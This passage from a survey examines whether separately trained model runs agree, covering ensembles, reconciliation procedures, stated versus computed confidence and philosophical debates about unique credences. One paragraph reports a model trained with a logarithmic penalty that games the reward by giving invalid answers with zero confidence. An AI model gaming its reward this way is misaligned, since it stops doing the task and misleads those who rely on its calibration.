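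In both comparisons, the ensemble wins if its spread is greater than the improvement from using the larger model:

spread of the S runs > average loss of the runs − loss of the larger model

The savings from pooling two models and from doubling one model's size both shrink as models grow, but the fitted laws imply that the saving from doubling shrinks faster. If these laws continue to hold, pooling must save more beyond some size. That size is very sensitive to the exponents. In an invented example, pooling two small models saves 0.015 nats per byte and doubling the model's size saves 0.030. If these savings fall with exponents of 0.15 and 0.30 respectively, they become equal once models have about 100 times as many weights. If the second exponent is 0.25 instead, it takes about 1,000 times as many.

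Most of the ensembles they tested still had a higher loss than the larger model. Their Pythia measurements illustrate the difference:

| Ensemble | Saving from pooling, nats per byte | Larger model | Saving from larger model, nats per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models of 14M weights | 0.024 | 31M weights | 0.091 |
| Three models of 162M weights | 0.023 | 405M weights | 0.070 |

The savings from pooling follow from the corrected spread. The larger model's saving is 3.9 times the ensemble's in the first row and 3.0 times in the second, so the gap narrows but remains large. Ensembles did better than the larger model in some comparisons on specialised data such as chess games and chemical formulas, where runs disagree more. They can also do better when text is scarce. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite *Pre-training under infinite compute*, which found that ensembles can outperform larger single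 models when training reuses the same data many times with carefully tuned regularisation.

These comparisons concern accuracy, and the ranking reverses for agreement. Doubling a model's size reduces the spread between repeated runs by only 9% to 13%, while pooling two runs halves it. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore have to choose between a more accurate model and one whose probabilities depend less on the seed.

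### What the gain from averaging implies about agreement

Averaging helps only if the models disagree, so a small gain from averaging implies close agreement. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, use this to prove limits on disagreement. They measure disagreement D as the mean squared difference between two models' predictions, and start from an identity:

D = 2 × (error of model 1 + error of model 2 − 2 × error of their average)

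Here "error" is mean squared error. For B and C, the right side is 2 × (0.090 + 0.090 − 2 × 0.058) = 0.128. The left side is the same, since the models differ by 0.8 on 20% of the claims and 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.128.

The average of two neural networks is itself a neural network. One can place the two side by side, feed both the same input and average their outputs, which gives a network with twice as many internal units. Its error cannot be lower than R(2n), the lowest error of any network with at most 2n units. If each of the original networks has an error within ε of R(n), the lowest possible at its own size, it follows that

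D ≤ 4 × (R(n) − R(2n) + ε)

Suppose the lowest possible error is 0.080 for networks of one size and 0.078 for networks twice that size, and that two networks of the smaller size both have errors within 0.001 of 0.080. Then D is at most 0.012, so the root-mean-square difference between their predictions is at most about 0.11. This bound holds for any two such networks, including two trained on the same data. When doubling the size would barely reduce the error, near-optimal networks must make similar predictions, even if their weights are very different.

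Eaton and colleagues prove similar limits for other methods, including stacking, which learns a weight for each member of an ensemble instead of weighting them equally. They suggest choosing a size at which doubling again brings little improvement, because such a model is efficient and likely to agree with others.

However, close agreement is possible even when error is high. In one of their examples, almost all the available models are useless and a very rare one is perfect. Small ensembles will probably contain only useless models, and adding a few more models barely helps. The learning curve is therefore flat, and two such ensembles agree closely even though both are inaccurate.

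The result is purely theoretical, and its main weakness for language models is that nobody knows ε, the distance between a trained network and the best network of its size. If ε in the example were 0.02 instead of 0.001, the limit on the root-mean-square difference would rise from 0.11 to 0.30. Eaton and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain the high agreement between language models that Gorecki and Hardt reported in 2025, but shared training data could also produce it.

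A network of twice the size can exactly reproduce an ensemble of two smaller ones, so the best larger network is at least as good as the ensemble. The ensemble can outperform a trained network of the same total size only if training fails to find that best network.

### Reconciling two models

Averaging always places the answer between the two models, even if one of them is right. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, propose a procedure that uses outcomes to decide which model should change. It has four steps:

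1. Find the questions on which the models' probabilities differ by more than a chosen amount ε. Stop if these are less than a chosen share α of all questions.
2. Divide them into those where the first model gives the higher probability and those where the second does.
3. In each group, compare each model's average probability with the share of claims that are true. Choose the model and group for which the squared gap, multiplied by the group's share of all questions, is largest.
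4. Shift that model's probabilities in that group by the gap, and return to step 1.

The procedure works because one model's probability is higher than the other's by more than ε on every question in a group. Their average probabilities therefore differ by more than ε, so at least one average must differ from the actual frequency of the outcome in that group by more than ε/2. If a model's average differs from the actual frequency by Δ on a share μ of the questions, correcting that gap lowers the model's mean squared error by μΔ².

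In the 100-claim example, the 20 disputed claims form two groups of ten, and half the claims in each group are true. On the first group, B's average probability is 0.9 and C's is 0.1, so both are off by 0.4. Shifting B's probabilities to 0.5 lowers its error by 0.1 × 0.4² = 0.016, from 0.090 to 0.074. The same correction on the second group lowers it to 0.058. C needs the same two corrections, so after four updates both models give 0.5 to every disputed claim.

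The procedure gives the same result as averaging here only because exactly half of the claims in each group are true. If nine of the ten claims in the first group were true, B's probability of 0.9 would already be right, so the procedure would leave it unchanged and move C's from 0.1 to 0.9, while averaging would give 0.5.

Roth and colleagues prove that, for any two models and any positive α and ε, the procedure ends with the models differing by more than ε on less than a fraction α of questions. Each update lowers the error of the model it changes by at least αε²/16. Because an error cannot fall below zero, the number of updates is at most 16/(αε²) times the sum of the two starting errors. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, this limit is 1,440 updates for B and C, but the procedure takes only four.

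In practice, the true frequencies are estimated from a sample of questions with known answers, which neither model may have trained on. Keeping the share of disputed questions below 2α requires on the order of 1/(α³ε²) questions, ignoring logarithmic terms and constant factors. This is about 200,000 questions for α = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, and 400 million for α = 0.01 and ε = 0.05. The required number does not depend on the size of the models, which is a considerable advantage for language models, but the questions must come from the same distribution as those on which the models will be used.

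### Agreement without truth

Roth and colleagues conclude that two equally accurate models that differ substantially cannot both be the best available, because their disagreement can be used to improve at least one of them. Earlier work on predictive multiplicity found many such pairs because it considered only models of one type, such as linear classifiers. Reconciliation can produce models outside that type.

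They emphasise that the procedure guarantees agreement, not truth. It changes only disputed claims, so B and C still give 0.9 to 40 claims that are all true. If both models were copies of B, there would be no disputes, and the procedure would stop at once without correcting any of B's errors. Even unlimited data on outcomes may not settle what a single event's probability was. If it rains on half of all days, the records look the same whether each day had a 50% chance of rain or rain was certain on a random half of days and impossible on the rest.

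Another objection is that the guarantee does not help a person whose case remains disputed. Roth and colleagues reply that such cases are few, so a decision-maker can examine them more carefully or use the more favourable probability.

### Tests of reconciliation

In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) tested the procedure on five datasets about people, including income, credit and reoffending records. They trained pairs of simple models, such as decision trees and logistic regressions, whose errors differed by at most 0.05 but whose probabilities differed by more than 0.2 on at least 5% of cases. Across 4,517 reconciliations, the procedure always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256 rounds. On separate test data, it reduced the share of disputed cases to zero in nearly every experiment,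 and the models' errors generally fell.

To combine more than two models, they reconciled two, kept one of the results, reconciled it with a third, and so on. The order affected the final error, which on the income data was 0.155 for one order and 0.146 for another. Reconciliation can therefore introduce a new arbitrary choice, the order of the models, while removing an old one.

Sequential reconciliation had a lower error than a majority vote, by 0.032 on average, but a vote is a weak competitor because it discards the models' confidence. Reconciliation was compared with plain averaging only on a regression task about crime, where averaging had the lower error. One clear advantage of reconciliation was that its results stayed good when some of the models were replaced with random guessing, as long as at least one good model remained. This may matter little for separate runs of one training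 recipe, which are usually about equally good, unless a run has become unstable.

None of these tests involved language models. The procedure needs only probabilities and outcomes, so researchers could apply it to two runs' answers to yes/no questions. They would need a large set of new questions whose answers people have already checked. The procedure does not directly cover next-token predictions, which spread probability over tens of thousands of options.

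## Whether runs agree in the confidence they state

No published study appears to have compared, question by question, the confidence stated by separately pretrained runs, or by models trained to state their confidence using different seeds of the same method. The existing measurements of agreement between runs concern computed probabilities, and they don't carry over to stated confidence because the number a model writes can be far from the one it computes. Researchers have measured how much one model's stated confidence changes with the wording of the request and from one reply to the next. A comparison of runs would have to separate these changes from the effect of the seed.

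### How researchers ask for confidence

Models are usually asked to state their confidence as a percentage or as a decimal between 0 and 1. They may do so in the same reply as the answer or in response to a follow-up request. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) uses a follow-up that shows the model its earlier answer, so that the model can't switch to another answer while rating the first. When a model trained with *ConfTuner* wrote its confidence before its answer instead of after it, its average calibration error on five sets of questions rose from 0.11 to 0.18.

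Some prompts ask for confidence in words rather than as a number. One prompt in *ConfTuner* defines "high" as 66% to 100%, "medium" as 33% to 66% and "low" as below 33%. Such a scale can hide or exaggerate differences between runs. Confidences of 70% and 95% both become "high", while 65% becomes "medium" and 67% becomes "high".

The third common method is P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when it judges its own answer. Many commercial services don't reveal this probability, so researchers using them ask the model in a follow-up to write down the probability that its answer is correct. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, also call this P(True), although it is a stated confidence. They put 99 trivia questions to two commercial models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. DeepSeek Flash answered 91%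 correctly, but the confidence it wrote in the follow-up averaged 78%. The confidence it wrote alongside its answers had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.13 for the follow-up. Two runs could therefore seem to disagree just because researchers had asked for their confidence in different ways.

### Why stated and computed confidence differ

Part of the gap arises because the two numbers are probabilities of different events. The computed probability of "Charles Darwin" is the probability that the model produces that exact wording, whereas its stated confidence is the probability that the answer is right, in any wording. A model could correctly state 95% confidence in an answer whose most probable wording has a probability of 0.57.

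The model may also default to certain numbers regardless of the question. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) found in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* that, before any confidence training, the stated confidences of GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B clustered around a few values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95.

Computed probabilities can be misleading too, so a gap between stated and computed confidence doesn't show which is wrong. They can be especially misleading in models that reason in writing before they answer. Such a model has usually settled on an answer in its reasoning, so it gives a high probability to repeating that answer at the end. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that the average probability of the answer's tokens had a calibration error of 0.36 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more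 than one passage.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured both computed and stated confidence on the same questions for five instruction-tuned models with three to eight billion weights. Computed confidence was the probability of the chosen letter, renormalised over the valid letters, and stated confidence came from a follow-up request. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options each, average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above average computed confidence.

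| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, computed | Calibration error, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

When the prompt asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, every model's stated confidence was still higher than both its accuracy and its computed confidence. But the result depends on the difficulty of the questions. On four easier sets, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than computed confidence and sometimes worse. All five models are also small and much weaker than the leading ones, so the gap may be a different size in leading models.

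Runs could agree in stated confidence simply because the models tend to state high confidence. Adding each model's calibration error for stated confidence to its accuracy gives an average stated confidence of about 0.85 to 0.98. Two runs that rarely state a confidence below 0.85 will seldom differ by more than 0.15, whatever the question.

Two runs can state similar confidence without agreeing about individual questions. A researcher can test for this by pairing one run's confidence on each question with the other run's confidence on a different question, chosen at random. If the mismatched pairs are as close as the matched ones, the runs agree only in their general habits. For example, two runs that each write 0.90 or 0.95 at random differ by 0.025 on average, both on the same question and on different ones.

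### Why public collections of runs can't easily supply the answer

The PolyPythias are poorly suited to this question because they are small, often do no better than guessing and have had no instruction tuning. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) points out that getting a stated confidence often requires a large instruction-tuned model. Damani and colleagues had to simplify the prompt even for Qwen2.5-7B, a base model about 17 times the size of the largest PolyPythias. When it still produced no usable number, they added the beginning of a sentence stating its confidence and let the model finish it.

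Even after instruction tuning, a model may not state its confidence as a readable number. With one rewording of the question that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested, fewer than 5% of Mistral-7B's replies contained a readable number on three of their five datasets, although the model did much better with most other wordings. Leaving out the unreadable replies would distort a comparison between two runs if one failed to give a number mainly on hard questions and the other did not.

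Researchers could avoid unreadable replies by reading the distribution over the numbers from 0 to 100 directly from the output layer, as *ConfTuner* does. This gives a number for any model, including a small base model. But a model that has never learned to rate its answers may favour numbers that are common in text, so two runs could give similar numbers even if they disagree about the question.

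The three Delphi runs with 9.7 billion weights are closer to the size needed. Researchers would first have to instruction-tune each run, and the fine-tuning seed would add further differences. To separate these from the differences due to pretraining, they would have to fine-tune each pretrained run several times with different seeds.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A suitable experiment would put the same questions to several separately pretrained runs, using several equivalent prompts and collecting several replies to each. Every run would have to rate the same claim. If one run names Darwin as the author of a book with 90% confidence and another names Wallace with 90% confidence, they state the same confidence in conflicting answers. Asking both for the probability that Darwin wrote the book would reveal the disagreement.

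For each claim, one can then write a stated confidence as a sum:

stated confidence = overall average + run effect + prompt effect + run-by-prompt effect + sampling error

A run-by-prompt effect occurs when rewording the request changes one run's confidence more than another's. The following invented example has two runs and two prompts. Each entry is the average of 100 replies with a standard deviation of 0.05.

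| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Run 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Each run average is 0.10 from the overall average, so the run contributes a variance of 0.10² = 0.0100. Each prompt average is 0.05 from the overall average, so the prompt contributes 0.0025. If the run and prompt effects only added up, run 1 would average 0.70 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.85 with prompt 1. It averages 0.90, and every other entry also differs from the sum of its effects by 0.05, so the run-by-prompt effect contributes another 0.0025. Sampling contributes 0.05² = 0.0025. The total is 0.0175, of which the run accounts for 57% and each of the other parts for 14%.

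A study with only one prompt would have found a gap of 0.30 or 0.10 between the runs, depending on the prompt, instead of the average of 0.20. With only one reply from each run, sampling would add an error with a standard deviation of about 0.07 to that gap.

These percentages describe only the four entries in the table. To estimate how much all possible runs vary, researchers would need more runs and prompts. They would also have to correct for the small number of each, as they do for spread, and subtract the sampling and run-by-prompt variation that remains in each run's average.

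With many claims, the run effect splits into a difference in general confidence and differences on particular claims. If run 1 states 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for three claims and run 2 states 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, run 2 is less confident in general, and recalibration could remove the difference. If run 2 instead states 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the runs have the same average but rank the claims in opposite orders, and no adjustment of overall confidence would make them agree. Three runs and a thousand claims could give a fair estimate of how much runs differ on particular claims, but would give a poor estimate of how much they differ in general confidence, because each run provides only one value for that.

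Sampling error is the easiest part to reduce. If a run writes "90", "95" and "80" with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 89.5. A researcher can calculate this from the output layer without collecting any replies. But if the model reasons before writing the number, those probabilities depend on the reasoning, so the researcher still has to sample several pieces of reasoning.

### What is known about prompts and sampling

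For the prompt part, Meyer and colleagues kept each model's answers fixed and asked for its confidence again in two ways. One request was a paraphrase. The other asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from one. They compared the results with the confidence from their original follow-up request:

| Model | New request | Average change | Answers that crossed 0.8 |
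|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 0.084 | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Reversed question | 0.043 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 0.053 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reversed question | 0.066 | 6.1% |

The last column matters to anyone who uses a confidence threshold, for example to send every answer below 0.8 to a human reviewer. The averages also don't show that confidence changed by at least 0.2 for 4% to 9% of the answers.

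The rows for Claude Sonnet 5 probably include some sampling error, because its service did not let the researchers set the temperature. DeepSeek Flash answered at temperature 0, which should remove most of that error, so its rows are better evidence of the effect of prompts. All these figures are rough, because they come from only 99 questions and two models. They do show that a difference of 0.05 between two runs given different prompts would be weak evidence about training.

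Confidence that changes little from prompt to prompt is not always a good sign. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of estimating confidence on eleven models. Most gave similar numbers when the prompt changed or the answer was reworded without changing its meaning, but they often gave similar numbers when the meaning changed too. Runs that gave 0.5 to every claim would also be perfectly stable, so a comparison of runs should include both true and false claims to check that the numbers depend on the content.

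The best evidence on sampling comes from a model that Damani and colleagues trained to state its confidence. It wrote a solution and an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a confidence. They sampled 16 complete replies to each question and calculated the standard deviation of the 16 confidences. They then kept one solution and its answer fixed and sampled 16 analyses. Confidence varied noticeably more across complete replies than across analyses of one solution.

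Some of this extra variation is appropriate, because complete replies can end in different answers, and a model should be more confident in some answers than in others. For a fixed answer, averaging the confidences from several analyses lowered their squared error only modestly. A comparison of runs therefore needs either many complete replies or a fixed claim that every run rates. Neither study varied the training seed, so neither shows whether the effect of the run would be larger or smaller than these other effects.

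### Training models to state their confidence

Some developers train models directly to state well-calibrated confidence. They use a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated probability equals the actual chance of being correct. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model answers some kind of question correctly 70% of the time, its average penalty is 0.21 if it states 0.70, 0.27 if it states 0.95, and 0.25 if it states 0.50.

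*ConfTuner* applies this rule to the distribution over number tokens. If qᵢ is the renormalised probability that the model writes the number i, and y is the outcome, the loss is

Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

For the run that writes "90", "95" and "80" with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is 0.014 if its answer is correct and 0.804 if wrong. The average loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the answer's chance of being correct. A model that reached this minimum would always write the same number for the same question and answer, so there would be no sampling error.

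The method lowered the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA from 0.48 to 0.04 after training on only 2,000 questions from that dataset. When the training questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the error on HotpotQA was 0.23. So what a model learns about stating confidence depends on its training questions.

Damani and colleagues train the answer and the confidence together by reinforcement learning. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. They subtract the Brier score from this reward:

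reward = y − (confidence − y)²

At a stated confidence of 0.9, the reward is 0.99 for a correct answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 0.1, the rewards are 0.19 and −0.01. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states p as its confidence, the average reward is p². This grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating that probability.

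The choice of scoring rule matters. If the penalty were the logarithmic loss used in pretraining, a model with a 30% chance of being right would score −0.31 on average for an honest answer, but 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. In a small prediction game, a model trained this way gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but never right. Two runs that both ended up like this would also agree perfectly in their stated confidence. On HotpotQA, however, training with the logarithmic penalty did not cause this collapse.

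Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.37 on HotpotQA when trained for correctness alone, and 0.03 when trained with the Brier term as well. Accuracy was about the same, at 63.0% without the term and 62.1% with it. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error averaged 0.46 without the term and 0.21 with it.

### Why this training need not make runs agree

A scoring rule compares a run's confidence with outcomes, not with another run's confidence. For a single question and a fixed answer, the outcome is either right or wrong, so a 70% chance makes sense only for a group of questions that the model cannot distinguish. Different runs may group questions differently.

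Two runs can give the same answers and both be perfectly calibrated, yet state different confidence in an answer. Suppose runs D and E give the same answers to 100 questions and get 60 right. Half the questions are about history and half about science, and half of each are short and half long. Both runs get 80% of the history questions and 40% of the science questions right, which works out to 70% of the short questions and 50% of the long ones. Run D has learned to base its confidence on subject, and run E on length. Each run states its accuracy for the group a question belongs to, so both are perfectly calibrated. But on a long question about history, run D states 0.80 and run E states 0.50.

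Run D has the better Brier score, with an average penalty of 0.20 against 0.23 for run E. Further training could lower run E's penalty, but only if run E learned to use the subject of the question. If both runs made the best possible use of subject and length, they would agree on these questions. The theorems about proper scoring rules describe this ideal case, where the penalty is at its minimum, but don't show how close two real runs would get to it or to each other.

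Confidence training could increase the gaps between runs. After training for correctness alone, Damani and colleagues' model stated almost all its confidences between 0.9 and 1.0. After training with the Brier term, it used the whole range from 0 to 1. Two models trained for correctness alone would therefore rarely differ by more than 0.1, while two trained with the Brier term could differ by much more. A wider gap would not necessarily mean that the runs agreed less in how they judged the questions, so the check with mismatched questions is needed here too.

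Coarse scales are another source of disagreement. *ConfTuner* also trains models to use the digits 0 to 9, where 4 stands for 0.44 and 5 for 0.56, with the dividing line at 0.50. If two runs' best estimates were 0.49 and 0.51, their ideal responses would be "4" and "5", which turns a difference of 0.02 into one of 0.11.

Steyvers and colleagues use another kind of training, which would probably preserve differences between runs. They sample several answers to each question and calculate the share that match the most common answer. They convert this share to the accuracy that usually goes with it, add a little noise, and train the model to state the result. For GPT-4.1-mini, this reduced the calibration error on GSM8K from 0.75 to 0.04. But if one run gave its most common answer nine times in ten and another gave the same answer only six times in ten, the two runs would learn to state different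 confidences in it, reflecting the difference in their computed probabilities.

### How far the effects of fine-tuning carry over

A model trained to state its confidence accurately on one task may not do so on another. When Steyvers and colleagues trained models to rate their confidence in single answers, the models did not get better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on that choice did not improve the single ratings either, but training on both tasks together gave broader improvements. *Confidence is Not Universal* reports a similar limit for two families of tasks, one based on reasoning and the other on finding or copying information. Confidence training carried over within each family, but training on one family made both calibration and accuracy worse on the other. Agreement between two runs' stated confidence on trivia questions would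 therefore be weak evidence that they agree on medical or legal ones.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's confidence even when that is not its purpose. *Confident in a Confidence Score* tests twelve confidence scores on six models and three tasks (translation, question answering and mathematics). The scores came from computed probabilities or from the similarity of repeated outputs, not from the models' statements. After fine-tuning, the scores were worse at ranking good outputs above bad ones in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104, and the direction could not be predicted from the model before fine-tuning. One of the experiments used three seeds but compared results for whole tasks, so it doesn't show whether the seeds gave similar confidence to the same output.

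Training can also produce a confidence that the model never states. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy before fine-tuning (0.04). After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.73, but the researchers measured that confidence with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the models' internal activations. Because both the training and the measure of confidence changed, the improvement doesn't show how much better the models would have become at stating their confidence.

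### Whether a model's statements are about its own probabilities

A model's stated confidence can match its computed probability even if the model has no access to that probability. Most models are likely to be confident about easy questions and unsure about hard ones, so a model that had learned to recognise hard questions could state sensible numbers from that alone.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) test whether a model's reports predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model. General knowledge of which questions are hard would help equally with both, so only an advantage for the model's own probabilities counts as introspection. They found no such advantage in the models they tested.

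Two runs of the same recipe would suit this test. Suppose, as an invented example, that run 1's stated confidences have a correlation of 0.60 with its own computed probabilities. If their correlation with run 2's computed probabilities is 0.59, run 1's statements contain almost nothing specific to run 1. If that second correlation is only 0.30, they reflect something that run 2 does not share. The experiment with several runs and prompts could include this test with little extra work, because it would only have to record each run's computed probability for the same claims.

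A test about language cannot establish whether the failure also applies to questions of fact. If it does, two runs that had both learned which questions people find hard might state nearly the same confidence while computing quite different probabilities. Two other runs might compute similar probabilities but state different confidence levels because fine-tuning had given them different habits.

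## Whether the same evidence should lead to one probability

Two models trained on the same text may assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to the same claim. Measuring this gap cannot show whether one of the numbers must be a mistake. Philosophers ask a similar question about people, which is whether a body of evidence supports exactly one credence in a claim or can support several. The question remains open for people who weigh evidence differently. But when two models differ only in their random seed, most of the arguments on both sides give no reason to prefer either number.

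### Uniqueness and permissivism

Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defines uniqueness as the claim that, for any body of evidence and any proposition, only one attitude to the proposition is rational. The attitude could be belief, suspended judgement or a precise credence such as 0.78. Permissivism holds that evidence sometimes allows more than one rational attitude, though a permissivist can agree that everyone should believe what their evidence entails. Moderate permissivists allow people with the same evidence to differ only in their credences, such as 0.5 and 0.7. More extreme ones also allow one person to believe a claim that another disbelieves.

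One argument for uniqueness is that evidence for a claim counts equally against its negation, so the same evidence can't support believing both. Uniqueness also easily explains why people should defer to experts. If the evidence settles the rational answer, people only need to know that an expert reasons well and has more evidence. A permissivist must also ask whether the expert weighs evidence the same way they do. Schoenfield accepts this, and gives the example of an atheist who doesn't defer to a priest about miracles, even though the priest knows more about the Bible.

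Permissivists appeal to cases in which careful people disagree. In an example from Gideon Rosen, palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems wrong to conclude that some of them are irrational. Alvin Goldman points out that people rarely share all their evidence, so differences in experience might explain such disputes. Schoenfield replies that palaeontologists get the relevant evidence from books and papers that they can all read. If experiences as remote as shopping counted as evidence about dinosaurs, we could no longer say that a palaeontologist has more evidence about them than a layperson who has visited more shops.

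A more theoretical argument is that uniqueness, if it holds for credences, implies that there is exactly one correct number for the claim that more than 300 elephants exist. It also implies that there is an exact number of black ravens, perhaps 28, that one has to see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black. General principles such as "infer the best explanation" don't produce such numbers, and Schoenfield notes that Rudolf Carnap tried and failed to find principles that do. Defenders of uniqueness may have to accept these numbers as facts with no further explanation.

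Permissivism also seems to let people who disagree regard one another as rational. In *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*, Walker argues that it cannot do this in many philosophical disputes.

### The arbitrariness argument

A well-known objection to permissivism comes from Roger White, whose *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) shaped the current debate. White imagines two pills, one that makes a person believe a claim and one that makes them disbelieve it. Following Schoenfield's account, one can set out the argument in six steps:

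1. Suppose a thinker's evidence permits both belief and disbelief in a claim, and the thinker knows this.
2. Examining the evidence will then lead to one of two equally rational beliefs.
3. Taking one of the pills at random will lead to one of the same two beliefs.
4. If the beliefs are equally rational, the two methods are equally likely to lead to the truth.
5. But examining the evidence is clearly a better way to find the truth than taking a random pill.
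6. So the evidence cannot permit both beliefs.

The argument also works for credences, with pills that produce 0.9 and 0.6.

Schoenfield rejects the fourth step. In her version of permissivism, what a person should believe depends partly on their epistemic standards. She describes these as a function from bodies of evidence to attitudes, which the person believes leads towards the truth. For a Bayesian, the standards could be a prior and its conditional probabilities. Several sets of standards can be rational, but each thinker expects their own to be the most reliable. A pill that changed only the thinker's belief might leave them with one that conflicts with their standards. If the pill also changed their standards, they would end up with standards they now consider less reliable. Either way, the thinker has a reason to examine the evidence instead of taking the pill.

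Under the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by its squared error, someone whose credence is 0.9 expects an average penalty of 0.09 from using 0.9 and 0.18 from using 0.6. Someone whose credence is 0.6 expects 0.24 from using 0.6 and 0.33 from using 0.9. Each expects their own number to do better, so neither regards it as arbitrary. But the same is true of any credence, so the calculation doesn't help a third person choose between the two.

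Schoenfield concedes that thinkers have no reason, independent of their standards, to trust those standards. She replies that defenders of uniqueness have the same problem, because they can't show independently that their standards are the uniquely rational ones. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a justification that presupposes no standards, but permissivism still has a disadvantage that uniqueness avoids. If uniqueness is true, knowing that one has reasoned rationally is usually an independent reason to expect one's belief to be true. Schoenfield accepts that this reason disappears when the evidence permits opposite beliefs, since it would support both equally.

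### Standards with an arbitrary origin

The appeal to a thinker's own standards seems weaker when the thinker acquired those standards by chance. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, between sentences true by meaning alone and sentences true because of how the world is. Harvard graduates tended to reject it, although they knew the same arguments. Cohen's choice of university influenced his belief but had no bearing on its truth, so philosophers call it an irrelevant influence.

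In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) considers a scholar who chose between the two universities by tossing a coin. He argues that the right response depends on how the university affected the scholar's thinking, and describes two possibilities.

In the *Same Standards* version, both universities teach the same standards, but students violate them by trusting the local experts too much. The scholar should then become less confident. Elga compares the scholar to a pilot who calculates that her plane has enough fuel, then realizes she is flying so high that a lack of oxygen could impair her reasoning without her noticing. The pilot should doubt the result even if her calculation is correct.

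In the *Different Standards* version, each university teaches different fundamental standards, which its students apply perfectly. Elga claims that the coin toss then gives the scholar no special reason for doubt. Otherwise, he argues, no reasonable person could ever learn that a coin toss had determined how they make judgements. He imagines parents who tossed a coin to decide which twin would receive a treatment that makes arguments for God's existence more persuasive. The treated twin could see video footage of the toss, and it would be absurd if she had to deny that it happened. Elga thinks any remaining unease comes from the general sceptical worry that a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might still be unjustified.

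Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, objects that such evidence can make error probable, not just possible. In her example, experimenters use hidden cues to make half the participants in a study misread data about pet therapy. A participant who learns this has about a 50% chance of having misread the data. She can't dismiss the problem by reasoning that she must have been lucky because pet therapy works and she believes it does.

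Vavova's principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. She thinks permissivism doesn't remove the worry about irrelevant influences, because an influence may have led someone to violate their own standards, or to form a false belief without being irrational.

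Schoenfield accepts the point about violated standards but not the one about falsehood. She imagines a perfectly rational thinker, alone in a cave, who considers the arguments about God and comes to believe in God. If the evidence permits either conclusion, the thinker has no independent reason to expect the belief to be true, even though nothing irrelevant influenced it. A rule that required such a reason would therefore eliminate permissive cases. Permissivism conflicts with the rule, but the example doesn't show which of them to give up.

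Schoenfield also discusses an odd consequence of her view. A permissivist should refuse a pill that would change their rational standards, but someone who learns that they took such a pill long ago need not worry. She explains the difference by saying that people should defer to their future selves only if those selves will have the same standards.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

Economists have studied a related question about people with different information. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

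In the proof, if the first person's posterior *q* is common knowledge, there is an event P, also common knowledge, within which that person would report *q* whatever they had privately learned. Averaging over everything they might have learned gives *q* as the probability of the disputed event given P. The same reasoning applies to the second person's posterior. Because both people start from the same prior, the probability given P is the same for both, so their posteriors are equal.

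Aumann illustrates the theorem with two people who start with a uniform prior over a coin's bias. Each tosses it once in private, and one sees heads and the other tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, one exchange may not be enough. The theorem implies that they will keep exchanging and revising their numbers until they agree.

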